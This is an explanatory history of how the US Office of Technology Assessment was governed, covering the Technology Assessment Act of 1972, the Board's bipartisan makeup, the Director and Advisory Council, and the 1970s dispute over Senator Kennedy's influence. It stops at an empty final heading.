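# How the US Office of Technology Assessment Was Governed: Its Board, Advisory Council and Study Requests

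## Why Congress put its own members in charge

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a US congressional agency that studied science and technology for lawmakers from 1974 to 1995. Congress created it through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 (the 1972 Act) and later stopped funding it, but never repealed the Act. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It was governed by the Technology Assessment Board (the Board), made up of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from the two parties. The Board appointed a Director to run the office and an Advisory Council, mostly of outsiders, to advise on its work.

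A technology assessment is a study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, written for policymakers. Hahn and Chalk (1972) used a broad definition in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a history of the law written within months of its passage. It covered indirect and delayed consequences as well as intended ones, and it counted "soft" social inventions as technology alongside machines and materials. They also insisted that an assessment does not decide whether anyone should use a technology and is not a way to slow one down.

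Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives, and does most of its detailed work in committees. Each committee covers its own field, such as agriculture or commerce. It hears witnesses, rewrites bills and decides which of them go to the full chamber. The chair normally comes from the chamber's majority party and largely controls the committee's agenda. The ranking minority member, the senior member from the other party, leads that party's work on the committee but has far less power over the agenda. Most OTA studies began with requests from these committees. Each two-year term of Congress is numbered, and the 92nd, which passed the 1972 Act, sat in 1971 and 1972. Bills that start in the House have the prefix H.R., and those that start in the Senate have the prefix S.

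### Two reasons for one office

The phrase "technology assessment" came from a House subcommittee on science chaired by Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut. Its October 1966 report listed the harms members had in mind: toxic pesticides, pollution, radioactive waste, workers losing their jobs to machines, electronic snooping and computer data banks. The report concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system for the good and bad results of technology. In a 1967 statement, Daddario warned that assessment could stifle progress, but also that technologists often failed to see the risks of their own inventions and that many of the effects were irreversible.

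Members of Congress also had an older grievance, which was that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle 1995) traces it to the early 1960s, when federal spending on research was rising fast and the President had scientists to advise him while Congress had almost none. George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal "on faith" from the executive branch. That summer Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska objected that the experts who testified for a scientific programme were often the people who had conceived it and would spend the money. His bill for a congressional science office never reached the Senate floor. In 1972 Charles Mosher of Ohio, the senior Republican on Daddario's old subcommittee, was still telling the House that executive agencies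 had Congress "outmanned and outgunned".

One office could provide both early warning and advice to match the executive's, and Daddario argued for it on both grounds. But the two purposes suggest different governing bodies. Early warning means looking into matters that no committee has yet asked about, including some that a committee or an industry would rather leave alone. That favours a board with outside scientists on it and a director free to open a study. Committees already want advice to match the executive's, and it is most useful when it bears on a bill they are considering and members trust that it is independent of the President. A board of elected members makes more sense for that purpose.

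### From five public members to none

Daddario's first bill, in March 1967, was a draft meant to start discussion. It proposed a board to inform both Congress and the executive branch, with all five members and the chairman chosen by the President. Later bills turned the proposal into an office for Congress alone and changed the balance of seats.

| Bill | Seats on the Board | Public members | Members of Congress |
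|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6698 (1967) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| H.R. 17046 (1970) | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| H.R. 18469 (1970) | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| H.R. 10243, as the House committee reported it (1971) | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| H.R. 10243, as the House passed it (February 1972) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The 1972 Act | 13 | 0 | 12 |

These figures come from the bill texts reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*. For H.R. 18469, the survey's narrative gives the Board 14 members, but the bill provided for 13, and the seats it lists add up to that number.

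In the bills of 1970 and 1971, the remaining seats went to the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's auditing office; the director of the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm in the Library of Congress; and, from H.R. 18469 onwards, OTA's Director. The House science committee wanted outsiders on the board because few members of Congress were scientists. It went further in H.R. 18469 and reserved the chair for a public member, as Elmer Staats, then Comptroller General, had recommended at the hearings. Staats thought this would look better to the public, and doubted that the government members would have the time.

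The public's share of Board seats was already shrinking before the bill reached the House floor. By 1971 outsiders and members of Congress had four seats each, so neither group could outvote the rest of the Board. Over the same period, the sponsors also played down the idea that OTA would keep watch on technology. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee in 1970 that societies were too complex for any committee to trace the effects of a technology, and that charging polluters a fee would work better. Industry critics talked of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that nobody intended to regulate every gadget, and the committee's September 1970 report described OTA's work as informational, with no element of control or recommendation.

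Daddario then left the House to run for governor of Connecticut, and John Davis, a Georgia Democrat, took over the bill. The House debated it on 8 February 1972. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, raised the first objection, which was that the Board was described in the committee's report as a "policymaking body". Davis dropped the phrase at once. H.R. Gross of Iowa, a Republican well known for frugality, complained of "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office, the auditing agency, could not do the work. Mosher had already answered this earlier in the debate, saying that auditors look at decisions after the fact, while the new office would look ahead.

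### The Brooks amendment

The more serious challenge came from Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee on Congressional Operations. Brooks supported expert advice for Congress but objected that the bill would let the President run the office. The President would appoint the four public members of the Board. He also appointed the Comptroller General, and he appointed the Librarian of Congress, who chose the head of the research service. The four public members, the Comptroller General and the head of the research service would form a majority of the Board and could pick the Director, who would also vote. Brooks counted this as "7 to 4" for the President against the members of Congress.

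Brooks's count of seven votes for the President is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that everyone who owed their seat directly or indirectly to a presidential appointment would vote the President's way. That includes the Comptroller General, whose agency audits the executive on behalf of Congress. The public members would also have needed the Senate's consent. But Brooks's point did not depend on all seven votes, since Congress would have held only four of the eleven board seats at an agency it was creating for its own use.

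His amendment replaced the whole Board with ten members of Congress, three from the majority party and two from the minority in each chamber. The public members, the two agency heads and the Director all lost their seats. The Director also lost the power to start studies, which passed to committee chairs and the Board alone. The office lost its powers to call hearings, report findings on its own authority and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A separate amendment, which Davis accepted without argument, ended the Director's freedom to hire and pay professional staff outside the usual rules.

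The House adopted the Brooks amendment by 29 votes to 19. It then passed the bill by 256 to 118, so only a small fraction of the members who voted on OTA that day had voted on who should control it. Kunkle concludes from Brooks's speech that the bill would have failed without its promise to strengthen Congress against the executive. The party figures are consistent with that, since Richard Nixon, a Republican, was president, and Democrats supported the bill by 180 to 39 while Republicans split 76 to 79. But several of the Republicans Kunkle quotes had doubts about the cost, so the figures don't settle the matter.

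### What the Senate put back

Davis argued for a more independent office at a Senate hearing on 2 March 1972. He said that few members of Congress had the range of knowledge needed to set sensible policies for OTA, and that the public would trust it more if outsiders were closely involved in its work. Knowing that the public seats might be lost for good, he also proposed a fallback for a Board made up only of members of Congress. Both chambers and both parties would have equal numbers. The Director would return to the Board, at least as a nonvoting member, and would again be able to start studies within the Board's policies. An advisory council of ten, eight of them from the public, would assist the Board.

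Brooks still argued to the senators that the majority party should have the majority of seats, because "those with the responsibility need to have the authority to act", and that staff should not be able to begin work that Congress had not authorised. Mosher wanted the parties to have equal numbers of seats so that the Board would not operate like a joint committee, which was roughly what Brooks was proposing. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts agreed with Brooks that only members of Congress should govern the office, and with Davis that the Director should have a non-voting seat and be able to initiate some studies.

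The Senate's version came close to Davis's fallback. As Hahn and Chalk set out the final law, it had these features:

- The Board grew to six members from each chamber, three from each party, and the Director returned as a non-voting thirteenth.
- The Director could again start studies, but only "in consultation with the Board".
- Subpoena power went to the Board, by majority vote, and the Director did not get it back.
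- A new Advisory Council had ten public members, two more than Davis had asked for, along with the Comptroller General and the head of the research service. It could only advise.

The Senate restored some of OTA's independence but weakened public access to its reports. Under the House bill, the reports "shall be made freely available to the public", with exceptions for secrets and the like. The Senate guaranteed them only to committees of Congress and wrote that the office "may" release them to everyone else. This was a real loss for an office whose inventor had hoped it would alert the country to coming harms.

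The legislative record suggests that the equal party split and the Advisory Council came from the Senate committee. Kunkle credits them to the conference committee, the small group of senators and representatives who reconcile two versions of a bill, but both features were in the bill the Senate passed on 14 September 1972. The conferees accepted that bill a week later with minor and technical changes. Davis and Mosher, who belonged to opposite parties and had managed the bill in the House, had already asked for an equal split in March as a condition of accepting a Board made up of politicians. Nixon signed the Act on 13 October.

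### An information service or an early warning?

Kunkle argues more broadly that Congress created OTA more because it wanted advice independent of the President than because it worried about technology, and that it therefore kept close control of the office. OTA answered committees' questions and never became the early-warning body that Daddario had imagined.

The wording of the Act only partly supports this. Its findings state that Congress lacks "independently developed" information, which was Miller and Mosher's complaint. But the section on OTA's duties says its "basic function" is to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which is Daddario's idea almost unchanged. Committees could request studies, but the Board could also start one itself, as could the Director after consulting the Board. The Act gave the Board influence over each of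 these routes. The Director served at its pleasure, and the Advisory Council reviewed the office's work when the Board asked it to. Whether OTA gave early warnings would therefore depend on whether the twelve members of Congress on the Board wanted them.

Kunkle's best evidence comes from what the Board did with its powers. At the Board's first joint meeting with the Advisory Council, in January 1974, some of the Council's outside members began to suggest subjects for study. Mosher, by then the Board's vice chairman, cautioned them that Congress would "immediately rebel" at any sign of OTA making policy. A few weeks later Kennedy, the first chairman, proposed a study of generic drugs to help his own health subcommittee settle a dispute between witnesses. The Board went ahead without the Council, which was not due to meet for another month. Daddario, now OTA's first Director, raised no objection.

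The thesis needs some adjustment on timing. By Kunkle's own account, Daddario and his colleagues stressed the informational side from 1970, when the charge of regulation by stealth began to hurt, and Brooks did not offer his amendment until 1972. The sponsors had therefore already begun to retreat, and congressional control made that retreat hard to reverse. Russell Peterson, who followed Daddario as Director, drew up a list of priorities for study and tried to bring ideas to Congress from outside. Kunkle reports that the Board disliked this bid for autonomy, and Peterson left after little more than a year.

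## What the Board, the Director and the Advisory Council could do

Peterson had no legal means of resisting a Board that disliked his plans. Under the 1972 Act, OTA consisted of the Board, which set its policies, and the Director, who carried them out. The Board's twelve members of Congress were thus part of the office, whereas most agencies answer to a congressional committee from outside. They appointed the Director and the Council's public members, approved the choice of deputy director, wrote their own rules of procedure and could take testimony under oath. They could also withhold a report from the public on the grounds that freedom-of-information law allows, such as trade secrets.

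### Twelve votes, six from each party

The President pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator, appointed the Board's six senators. The Speaker, who presides over the House and leads its majority party, appointed the six representatives. Each chamber's Board seats remained equally split between the parties even when an election changed the chamber's majority.

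The Act guaranteed the minority its seats, but minority leaders could not decide who filled them because both appointing officers came from the majority. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2019 bill to revive OTA would have had the leaders of both parties in each chamber make the appointments jointly.

According to OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), the first Board met on 10 April 1973, seven months before OTA had any money. Davis, Mosher and Kennedy had seats, but Brooks did not.

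The Act required a majority of the Board's members to approve a subpoena or the reporting of any recommendation. That meant seven votes, whether or not the nonvoting Director was counted as a member. The twelve voting members were split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and the chair had no casting vote, so neither party could reach seven without at least one vote from the other. A six-to-six tie would also defeat ordinary business decided by simple majority, although the Act set no quorum and left most procedure to the Board.

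Equal numbers protected each party from the other, but did not necessarily protect OTA from an individual politician. A member with all six votes from their own party needed only one more for a majority. A member with friends in both parties could put together seven votes in other ways, and nothing in the Act limited how often the same seven could agree. Members who had no strong view of a proposed study also had little reason to oppose a colleague who cared about it a great deal. Six members could block anything that needed a majority, but they could not make the Board act.

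OTA never used its subpoena power, according to *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with former OTA assistant director Peter Blair in the *Statecraft* interview series. Blair said that by the 1980s many Board members also chaired standing committees, the permanent committees of each chamber, and probably thought a subpoena from OTA would be an overreach. If an agency was slow to hand over information, OTA's staff could ask a Board member for help, and that member's own committee could issue a subpoena if necessary.

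Blair gave the example of federal energy research managers, who were sometimes reluctant to share cost and performance data, but OTA "usually prevailed". The Act required executive agencies to supply information when OTA asked for it, even without a subpoena.

The rule on recommendations applied even less often. By Blair's account, OTA made policy recommendations only in its first assessment, decided that this had probably been a mistake, and afterwards set out the strengths and weaknesses of different options.

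### A chair that changed chambers

The chair of the Board alternated between the Senate and the House with each new Congress, every two years. In even-numbered Congresses, the six representatives on the Board chose one of their own as chair, and the six senators chose the vice chair. In odd-numbered Congresses, the roles were reversed.

| Congress | Years | Chair from | Chair | Vice chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
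| 93rd | 1973–74 | Senate | Edward Kennedy (D) | Charles Mosher (R) |
| 94th | 1975–76 | House | Olin Teague (D) | Clifford Case (R) |
| 95th | 1977–78 | Senate | Edward Kennedy (D) | Marjorie Holt (R), then Larry Winn (R) from September 1977 |
| 96th | 1979–80 | House | Morris Udall (D) | – |
| 97th | 1981–82 | Senate | – | – |
| 98th | 1983–84 | House | Morris Udall (D) | – |
| 99th | 1985–86 | Senate | – | – |
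| 100th | 1987–88 | House | – | – |
| 101st | 1989–90 | Senate | Edward Kennedy (D) | Clarence Miller (R) |
| 102nd | 1991–92 | House | – | – |
| 103rd | 1993–94 | Senate | Edward Kennedy (D) | Don Sundquist (R) |

A dash marks an unconfirmed name. Most of the other names come from OTA's annual reports, including Office of Technology Assessment (1974, 1975, 1984). The Congressional Research Service identifies Udall as chairman in March 1979. The names for the 101st and 103rd Congresses appear in the Board list in an Office of Technology Assessment study and in *The Technology Assessment Board*, a page in OTA's archive.

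The Act required the vice chair to come from a different chamber than the chair but did not specify a party. In each of the five Congresses for which both names are confirmed, the vice chair also came from a different party than the chair. When Holt gave up the vice chair's post in 1977, another Republican took it. The voting rules encouraged this custom. Each chamber's group on the Board had three Democrats and three Republicans, so neither party could elect a chair or vice chair alone, and sharing the two posts was an obvious bargain.

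Alternation limited how long anyone could chair the Board continuously, but the same person could return later. Kennedy chaired it in four of the six Congresses when it was a senator's turn.

The chair's formal powers were modest. The chair could sign subpoenas, but only after the Board had voted for them, and any voting member could administer an oath. In practice the chair also had to defend OTA's budget. Teague wrote in 1976 that he had to justify it to the Appropriations Committees each year, and those committees could cut OTA's money whatever the Board decided.

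### A Director without a vote

The Director served for six years "unless sooner removed by the Board". The Act listed no grounds for removal and gave the Director no right of appeal. A full term spanned three Congresses, so a Director who completed one would see the Board's chair change at least twice.

The Director hired staff, set their pay within the Board's policies and ran the office from day to day. The Board could delegate further powers to the Director. If the post fell vacant, the deputy took over, as Daniel De Simone did between Daddario's departure in July 1977 and Peterson's arrival in January 1978.

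Without a vote, the Director depended on the Board, but the Board's equal split between the parties offered some protection. A party-line vote to dismiss a Director would end in a tie and the Director would stay, so the main danger was annoying members of both parties. A tie would also prevent either party from installing a Director alone.

Blair told Statecraft that Peterson's list of priorities worried the many committee chairs on the Board. OTA could afford only so many studies, and the chairs feared losing the ones their committees wanted. The dispute was over who chose OTA's work, and the rule on how many Board seats each party held had no bearing on it.

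### Advice on request

The Advisory Council was what remained of the idea that outsiders should help run OTA. The Board chose the Council's ten public members for distinction in science or engineering, experience in managing technological work, or contributions to education or public life. They served staggered four-year terms, and the Board could not appoint anyone more than twice. The Council elected its chair and vice chair from among these public members.

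The Advisory Council had duties only "upon request by the Board". When asked, the Council reviewed OTA's activities, proposals for new studies and the findings of finished ones, and took on other related tasks. The Board didn't have to consult the Council, wait for its answer or follow its advice.

The arrangement could still produce useful work. In 1975 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to review the Defense Department's estimates of how many civilians a limited nuclear attack would harm. Two Council members had relevant experience. Jerome Wiesner, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been a presidential science adviser, and Harold Brown, the Council's chairman and president of the California Institute of Technology, had been Secretary of the Air Force. According to OTA's annual report (Office of Technology Assessment, 1976), Wiesner set up and chaired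 a panel of experts that included Brown. The panel found that the estimates left out some of the likely effects and advised the committee to press the department for more information instead of having OTA do its own study.

Brown was nonetheless dissatisfied. In a letter to Teague dated 10 December 1975, Brown resigned as chairman of the Council, while remaining a member, and assessed its first two years. Brown put some of the blame on the members. Their backgrounds were so different that they found it hard to agree on how to proceed, and few of them, least of all Brown, had put in enough time. But they had also often had "very little time to comment on proposed assessments" before the Board approved them. Brown understood that committees sometimes needed a quick answer, but the experience had led members to question whether the Council was of any value. Brown wrote that, of the Board, the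 office and the Council, "the Council is probably the least important".

The letter made several proposals:

- The Board and the Council should share a breakfast or lunch at each Council meeting, about every other month.
- The Council's chairman should attend Board meetings as an invited guest.
- The Board should turn down more requests, since many were for literature searches or economic studies that other congressional agencies could do.
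- The Board should settle on a balance between immediate problems and longer-term ones, so that OTA could give the early warnings the Council thought were part of its job.

Teague replied on 10 February 1976 and agreed with most of what Brown had said. He wrote that more frequent meetings would be desirable but that congressional schedules made them very difficult. He didn't address the guest seat at Board meetings or the complaint about having too little time to comment. He also corrected what he called a misunderstanding, that the Act had created three bodies. He explained that it had created one office, made up of the Board and the Director, with a Council to assist the Board and help it keep in touch with the public.

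This reading of the statute was correct, but it did not answer Brown's complaint. If the Council existed to assist the Board, it still needed to see proposals before the Board decided on them. Teague did offer the Council substantive work, identifying long-range subjects whose importance Congress might not yet see, which was close to the early-warning role Daddario had wanted for OTA. He was also more welcoming than Mosher, who had cautioned the Council in 1974.

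In July 1977 the Board approved a plan to set aside about a quarter of OTA's project money for longer-term studies that Congress was not yet asking for, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978). The Council began to meet every month instead of every other month. The Board also assigned the Council to suggest people for its own vacant seats, plan a review of OTA and screen candidates for Director.

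Daddario was more critical, telling the House science subcommittee on 27 September 1977, a few months after he left OTA, that Congress had invented the Council in "a hurried effort" to give the public some new way of contributing, and that its role was unfortunately "ill-defined" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). "Hurried" seems fair, since Davis had proposed the Council about three weeks after the House voted to remove the public members from the Board. "Ill-defined" is only half right, because the Act was clear about when the Council should advise but vague about its purpose. A member could reasonably think of it as a panel of experts, a voice for the public or a source of new ideas.

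In its report for 1977, the Council, chaired by Wiesner, conceded that "it must improve its own activities if it is to justify its existence". It blamed a lack of time. Members had demanding full-time jobs, missed Board meetings and could not follow OTA's studies as closely as they should. The Council suggested adding members. That would have spread the work, but the Council would still have had no right to see a proposal before the Board voted. Brown's letter had raised both the lack of time and the lack of this right, which only the Board or Congress could grant.

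The Council later took on a larger role, though its powers did not change. Blair says that John Gibbons, Peterson's successor, asked it to help OTA prepare for subjects likely to come before Congress, although it still did not start studies itself. By 1989–90 its members included the astronaut Sally Ride and William Perry, a future Secretary of Defense. James Hunt, its last chairman, served for eight years, the maximum of two full terms, and reported having reviewed all of OTA's research programmes. A Director who wanted the Council's help could make good use of it, but its influence depended on the goodwill of the Director and the Board.

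### The last Board and the law today

Republicans won both chambers in the November 1994 elections. The new Congress, the 104th, was even-numbered, so the chair was due to pass to a representative, but the House never formally appointed its six Board members. The senators' membership carried over from one Congress to the next, and they served as the Board until the office closed, according to the Congressional Research Service, which relies here on Blair's history of OTA. The Act allowed the remaining members to carry on despite vacancies.

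OTA's own publications are hard to reconcile on who sat on the Board in the 104th Congress. Its archived page on the Board lists the members from the 103rd Congress and notes that the Board for the 104th "had not yet been appointed". But the Office of Technology Assessment lists ten members, five from each chamber, at the Board's last meeting on 13 October 1995, two weeks after the office had shut and exactly 23 years after Nixon signed the Act. All five representatives had served on the previous Board and seem to have carried on without new appointments.

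The same report calls Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, both "chairman" and "Chair-designee." "Chair-designee" looks more accurate, since only appointed House members could elect a chair from among themselves. Kennedy was vice chairman.

Nobody had replaced Sundquist or Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota, both Republicans, so the ten people at the last meeting were six Democrats and four Republicans, even though Republicans controlled Congress. Among the senators, Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to two. The Act provided for equal numbers from each party, but the Board could still become unbalanced if nobody filled the vacancies. The imbalance seems to have mattered little, because Republicans on the Board, including Houghton and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, fought alongside the Democrats to keep OTA's funding.

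The law governing OTA has hardly changed. The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, shows only one amendment to OTA's provisions by 1994, which concerned Council members' travel expenses. The U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2023) shows that the section creating the office, with its Board and Director, was still in force in January 2024.

Restarting OTA would take a new Board as well as money, although Blair told Statecraft that, because the law still authorises OTA, Congress would only have to provide the money. In 2019 the House voted to include $6 million for this in a spending bill, but the final law left it out. There has been no Board since 1995, and only a Board can appoint a Director or the public members of the Council. The Speaker and the President pro tempore would first have to name a new one.

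## The dispute over Senator Kennedy's influence

Although OTA's Board had equal numbers of members from each party, critics suspected that Senator Edward Kennedy controlled the agency. They accused him of trying to take it over in 1973, before it had any funding, and again in 1977, when the Board's vice chair resigned in protest.

### A "shadow government"

On 27 March 1973, two weeks before the Board first met, the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Jude Wanniski headed "Teddy Kennedy's 'Shadow Government'". According to *Interviewer's Briefing Materials* (Martin and Peters, 2006), a chronology compiled for an oral history of Kennedy's career, Wanniski suggested that Kennedy would use OTA's resources to help launch a run for president in 1976.

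Kennedy's science adviser, Mottur (2006), recalls in *Ellis Mottur Oral History* that OTA nearly lost its first budget because of the article. Senator Ernest Hollings, a Board member, came back from budget talks with the House and told Mottur that OTA was dead. Elford Cederberg of Michigan, the senior Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, had refused to fund OTA because he saw it as a shadow government for Kennedy, and the committee's Democratic chairman had gone along with him.

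Mottur learned that Dow Chemical was the biggest employer in Cederberg's district. He approached a Dow executive, Levi Leathers, about a seat on the Advisory Council, and suggested that Dow's chairman speak to Cederberg. Cederberg then wrote to Kennedy asking for Leathers's appointment and promising to support OTA's funding. Leathers joined the Council.

Mottur told the story to show how Kennedy's staff got things done, and he may have exaggerated in saying that OTA would not have existed otherwise. The story is also awkward for Kennedy's side, because his aide was using a seat on OTA's independent Council to win over a congressman before OTA had even opened. Mottur defended this by saying that Kennedy wanted conservatives on the Council anyway, for balance.

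### Senators' aides inside OTA

The best contemporary account of the dispute is an article by the journalist Colin Norman, published in *Technology Review* in autumn 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) included it in *The OTA Legacy*, a collection it issued when it closed. Norman reported that most senators on the Board had some of their own aides working at OTA. Other OTA officials complained that political appointees had no place in a nonpartisan office. David Burnham of the *New York Times* wrote in 1984 that many of the early staff had worked "almost directly" for Board members, and that most projects had served those members' political needs.

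Mottur became an assistant director of OTA but said "I wasn't ever working for Mim", meaning Daddario. He continued to write speeches for Kennedy and work on his legislation. At OTA he handled relations with the Board and the Advisory Council, and chaired the staff group that decided how to approach each new study. He also ran a research policy programme that reported to the Council instead of the Director. Mottur said Daddario was friendly but knew he needed Kennedy's approval for things.

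An assistant director who answered to a senator undercut the Director's authority over the staff. Daddario resisted at least once. In *Interview 2 with Ellis Mottur* (Mottur, 2009), the former aide recalled that at the Board's first public meeting, Daddario had the tables pushed back towards the wall so that aides could not sit behind the members. Mottur knelt behind Kennedy's chair instead, and Representative Morris Udall passed him a note joking that he must have taken vows for the priesthood. Mottur thought that Daddario, once a prominent congressman himself, disliked being beholden to people he regarded as his equals.

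### The resignations of 1977

Kennedy returned to the chair at the start of 1977, when it was the Senate's turn to hold it. On 18 May, OTA announced Daddario's resignation. Daddario wrote that he had always planned to leave once the office had completed its first phase, and Norman confirmed that Daddario had long said so.

William Safire, a conservative *New York Times* columnist who had written speeches for Richard Nixon, claimed instead on 26 May that Kennedy had forced Daddario out. Safire wrote that Kennedy would now install Mottur as Director and use OTA as an extension of his personal staff. According to Norman, Safire's source was Marjorie Holt, a conservative Republican from Maryland and the Board's vice chair. Kennedy's press secretary replied that Kennedy had never intended to make Mottur Director.

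Holt also resigned from the Board, telling Kennedy in a letter that he and his allies dominated it so completely that she could no longer influence OTA's policies. Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, left too, but he said only that his other Senate duties had grown and he had no time for OTA. Norman accepted that Schweiker was not protesting but still found his departure telling, because members of Congress seldom give up a seat that brings them influence or publicity.

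The sources disagree about when Holt resigned. Norman writes that she quit within a week of Daddario and that Schweiker quit a week after her, which would put both departures at the beginning of June or earlier. But the Office of Technology Assessment's annual report for 1977 gives 14 June for Schweiker and 1 July for Holt. Holt's date is the day her resignation took effect, so she probably wrote her letter some weeks before. If Schweiker resigned a week after her, she wrote it around 7 June. She had certainly complained in public by 18 June, the date of a *Congressional Quarterly* report cited in Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

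### Holt's three quarrels with Kennedy

Holt had opposed Kennedy on three matters that year. Norman wrote that she lost on all three, but one had turned out as she wanted by the time his article appeared.

That one concerned Fred Bucy, the president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, who was up for a second term on the Advisory Council. Kennedy objected, citing Bucy's attendance record, but Holt believed his real objection was to Bucy's policy views. In July, after Holt had left, the Board gave Bucy another four years. It also appointed Charles Kimball of the Midwest Research Institute to the seat that Harold Brown had given up in January, when he became Secretary of Defense. The reason the Board came to accept Bucy is unclear, but after two Republican resignations and a hostile column in the *New York Times*, it had good reason to avoid another fight over a conservative businessman.

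The second quarrel was about who should review OTA's work. Kennedy proposed that the Advisory Council do it, but Holt expected a biased result because she thought the Council was too close to him. The Council's chairman, Jerome Wiesner, had been President John F. Kennedy's science adviser. A review was overdue, since OTA had produced more than 40 reports and, as Norman pointed out, nobody had looked closely at their quality or influence. The Board asked the Council to go ahead, but the review did not take place as planned, and House hearings became the main examination of OTA's record.

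The last dispute was over saccharin, an artificial sweetener that the government proposed to ban. Kennedy wanted a quick study of the data behind the proposal. Holt said that the study would add nothing to the debate and that Kennedy only wanted support for his own position. OTA finished the study before the end of the year.

Like the generic drugs study that Kennedy had proposed in 1974, the saccharin request was close to his work on health in the Senate. This does not make either study biased, because Congress had set up OTA partly to help members with disputes of this kind. But Holt's worry was reasonable. A chairman who could steer quick studies towards his own legislative interests would benefit more from OTA than other members, even if the studies were fair.

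### How much control Kennedy had

The evidence supports Holt's complaint better than Safire's. Norman, who was sceptical of the takeover story, still wrote that Kennedy "certainly dominates" the Board and that his views usually prevailed. He attributed this partly to Kennedy being perhaps its most active and interested member. Schweiker's lack of time for OTA fits that explanation.

Kennedy's critics attributed his influence to his aides at OTA and his ties to Wiesner. Most of the senators on the Board had aides there, so the first criticism applied to the whole arrangement and not only to Kennedy. The Council had elected Wiesner as its chairman in January 1976, while Olin Teague chaired the Board, although some press accounts said that Kennedy had appointed him. Wiesner's ties to Kennedy still mattered because Mottur's research programme answered to the Council. For part of this period,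 a Kennedy aide seems to have been running a programme inside OTA under a Council chairman close to Kennedy, without the Director's involvement.

Safire's story of a plot to install Mottur is much weaker. Daddario had his own reasons for leaving, and the Board took five months to replace him. It received more than 200 nominations and on 27 October offered the post to Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware who had also run a research division at the chemical company du Pont. Peterson was not a member of Kennedy's personal staff. His selection does not show what Kennedy wanted in May, because by October the publicity would have made Mottur a very difficult choice. But the only known source for Safire's claim was Holt, who was already at odds with Kennedy.

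Mottur argued that a partisan OTA would have been useless to Kennedy because nobody would have believed its reports, and that Kennedy stood to gain more by running a fair office well because opponents already called him an extreme partisan. Mottur said this was why Kennedy had wanted equal party seats on the Board. The argument is plausible about the content of OTA's reports but less persuasive about staffing and the choice of studies, where Kennedy could benefit without anyone slanting a conclusion.

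Norman also reported that on the few occasions when the Board divided over a major question, those who voted against Kennedy were Holt, the other two House Republicans and Teague, a Democrat. They were four of the Board's six representatives, and none of its six senators joined them. If everyone voted, Kennedy won by eight to four, with the support of all three Republican senators.

This suggests that the Board was split between House and Senate as well as between the parties, though Norman gave no vote counts and some members may have been absent. Other evidence fits this inference. Mottur recalled that Clifford Case, a Republican senator from New Jersey, had backed Kennedy for the chair at the outset, and that the other two Republican senators then backed him too. The senators also had the aides at OTA, so they had more to lose from a change.

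If the inference is right, the equal party split worked as its designers intended but still left Holt powerless. Kennedy needed Republican votes to win, and he got them from Republican senators.

### Budget cuts, hearings and a new Director

In late July 1977, House and Senate negotiators gave OTA just over $7 million for the coming fiscal year, about $1.6 million less than it had requested. They also ordered it to cut its staff, and a legal limit of 130 took effect. Daniel De Simone, the acting Director, wrote in the annual report that OTA had to let people go, that morale had suffered and that the office would have to rely more on outsiders. It was already using more than 450 consultants and about 230 contractors.

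Norman thought the cut showed that OTA had yet to prove its usefulness to the appropriations committees. He did not describe it as punishment for the dispute over Kennedy, though the timing makes it look like that. A House commission had already found in 1976 that OTA's internal management was in disarray and its role confused.

The House science committee held three sets of hearings on OTA in 1977, the first time a legislative committee had called the office to account, and continued them in 1978. The hearings, held by the subcommittee that Daddario had once chaired, covered much more than Kennedy's influence. De Simone had to address whether OTA was giving early warnings and whether it paid too much attention to the harm that technology might do. *Review of the Office of Technology Assessment and Its Organic Act* (Knezo 1978), which Knezo and colleagues from the Congressional Research Service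 wrote for the subcommittee, summarised the hearings. De Simone had thought the committee might propose changes to the 1972 Act, but Congress left OTA's governance as it was.

The new Director, Peterson, won complete control of staff appointments, Burnham reported. The Act had always given the Director the power to hire, and Peterson got the Board to respect it. Martin and Peters note that he later received credit for barring Board members' aides from also working at OTA. He does not seem to have removed everyone with political connections, though. A congressional directory still listed Mottur as an OTA programme manager in 1978, and he did not leave until 1979.

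Peterson's preference for long-term projects still annoyed the committees, but the Board remained polite in public. At its meeting on 31 January 1979, Kennedy handed the chair to Udall and both men praised Peterson's first year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Newsletter* (1979). Peterson left soon afterwards to lead the National Audubon Society, a conservation group.

His successor, John Gibbons, was a physicist who had directed an energy and environment centre at the University of Tennessee. Kunkle writes that many insiders saw the appointment as OTA's last chance. Gibbons kept control of hiring but was quicker to help committees with immediate problems. He began an annual survey of their needs and stopped cost overruns. In September 1979 the Board adopted a policy on the Director's responsibilities that let him spend up to $30,000 looking into a subject without asking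 for approval.

By 1984 the Board's meetings averaged less than an hour, and it usually approved the Director's proposals by acclamation. Warner explains that OTA's staff had already worked out any difficulties with the members' aides. The aides therefore still had a say in OTA's work, but they now negotiated with the office for their employers instead of holding jobs in it. That was probably a bigger change than any in the Board's formal rules.

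### What later critics made of it

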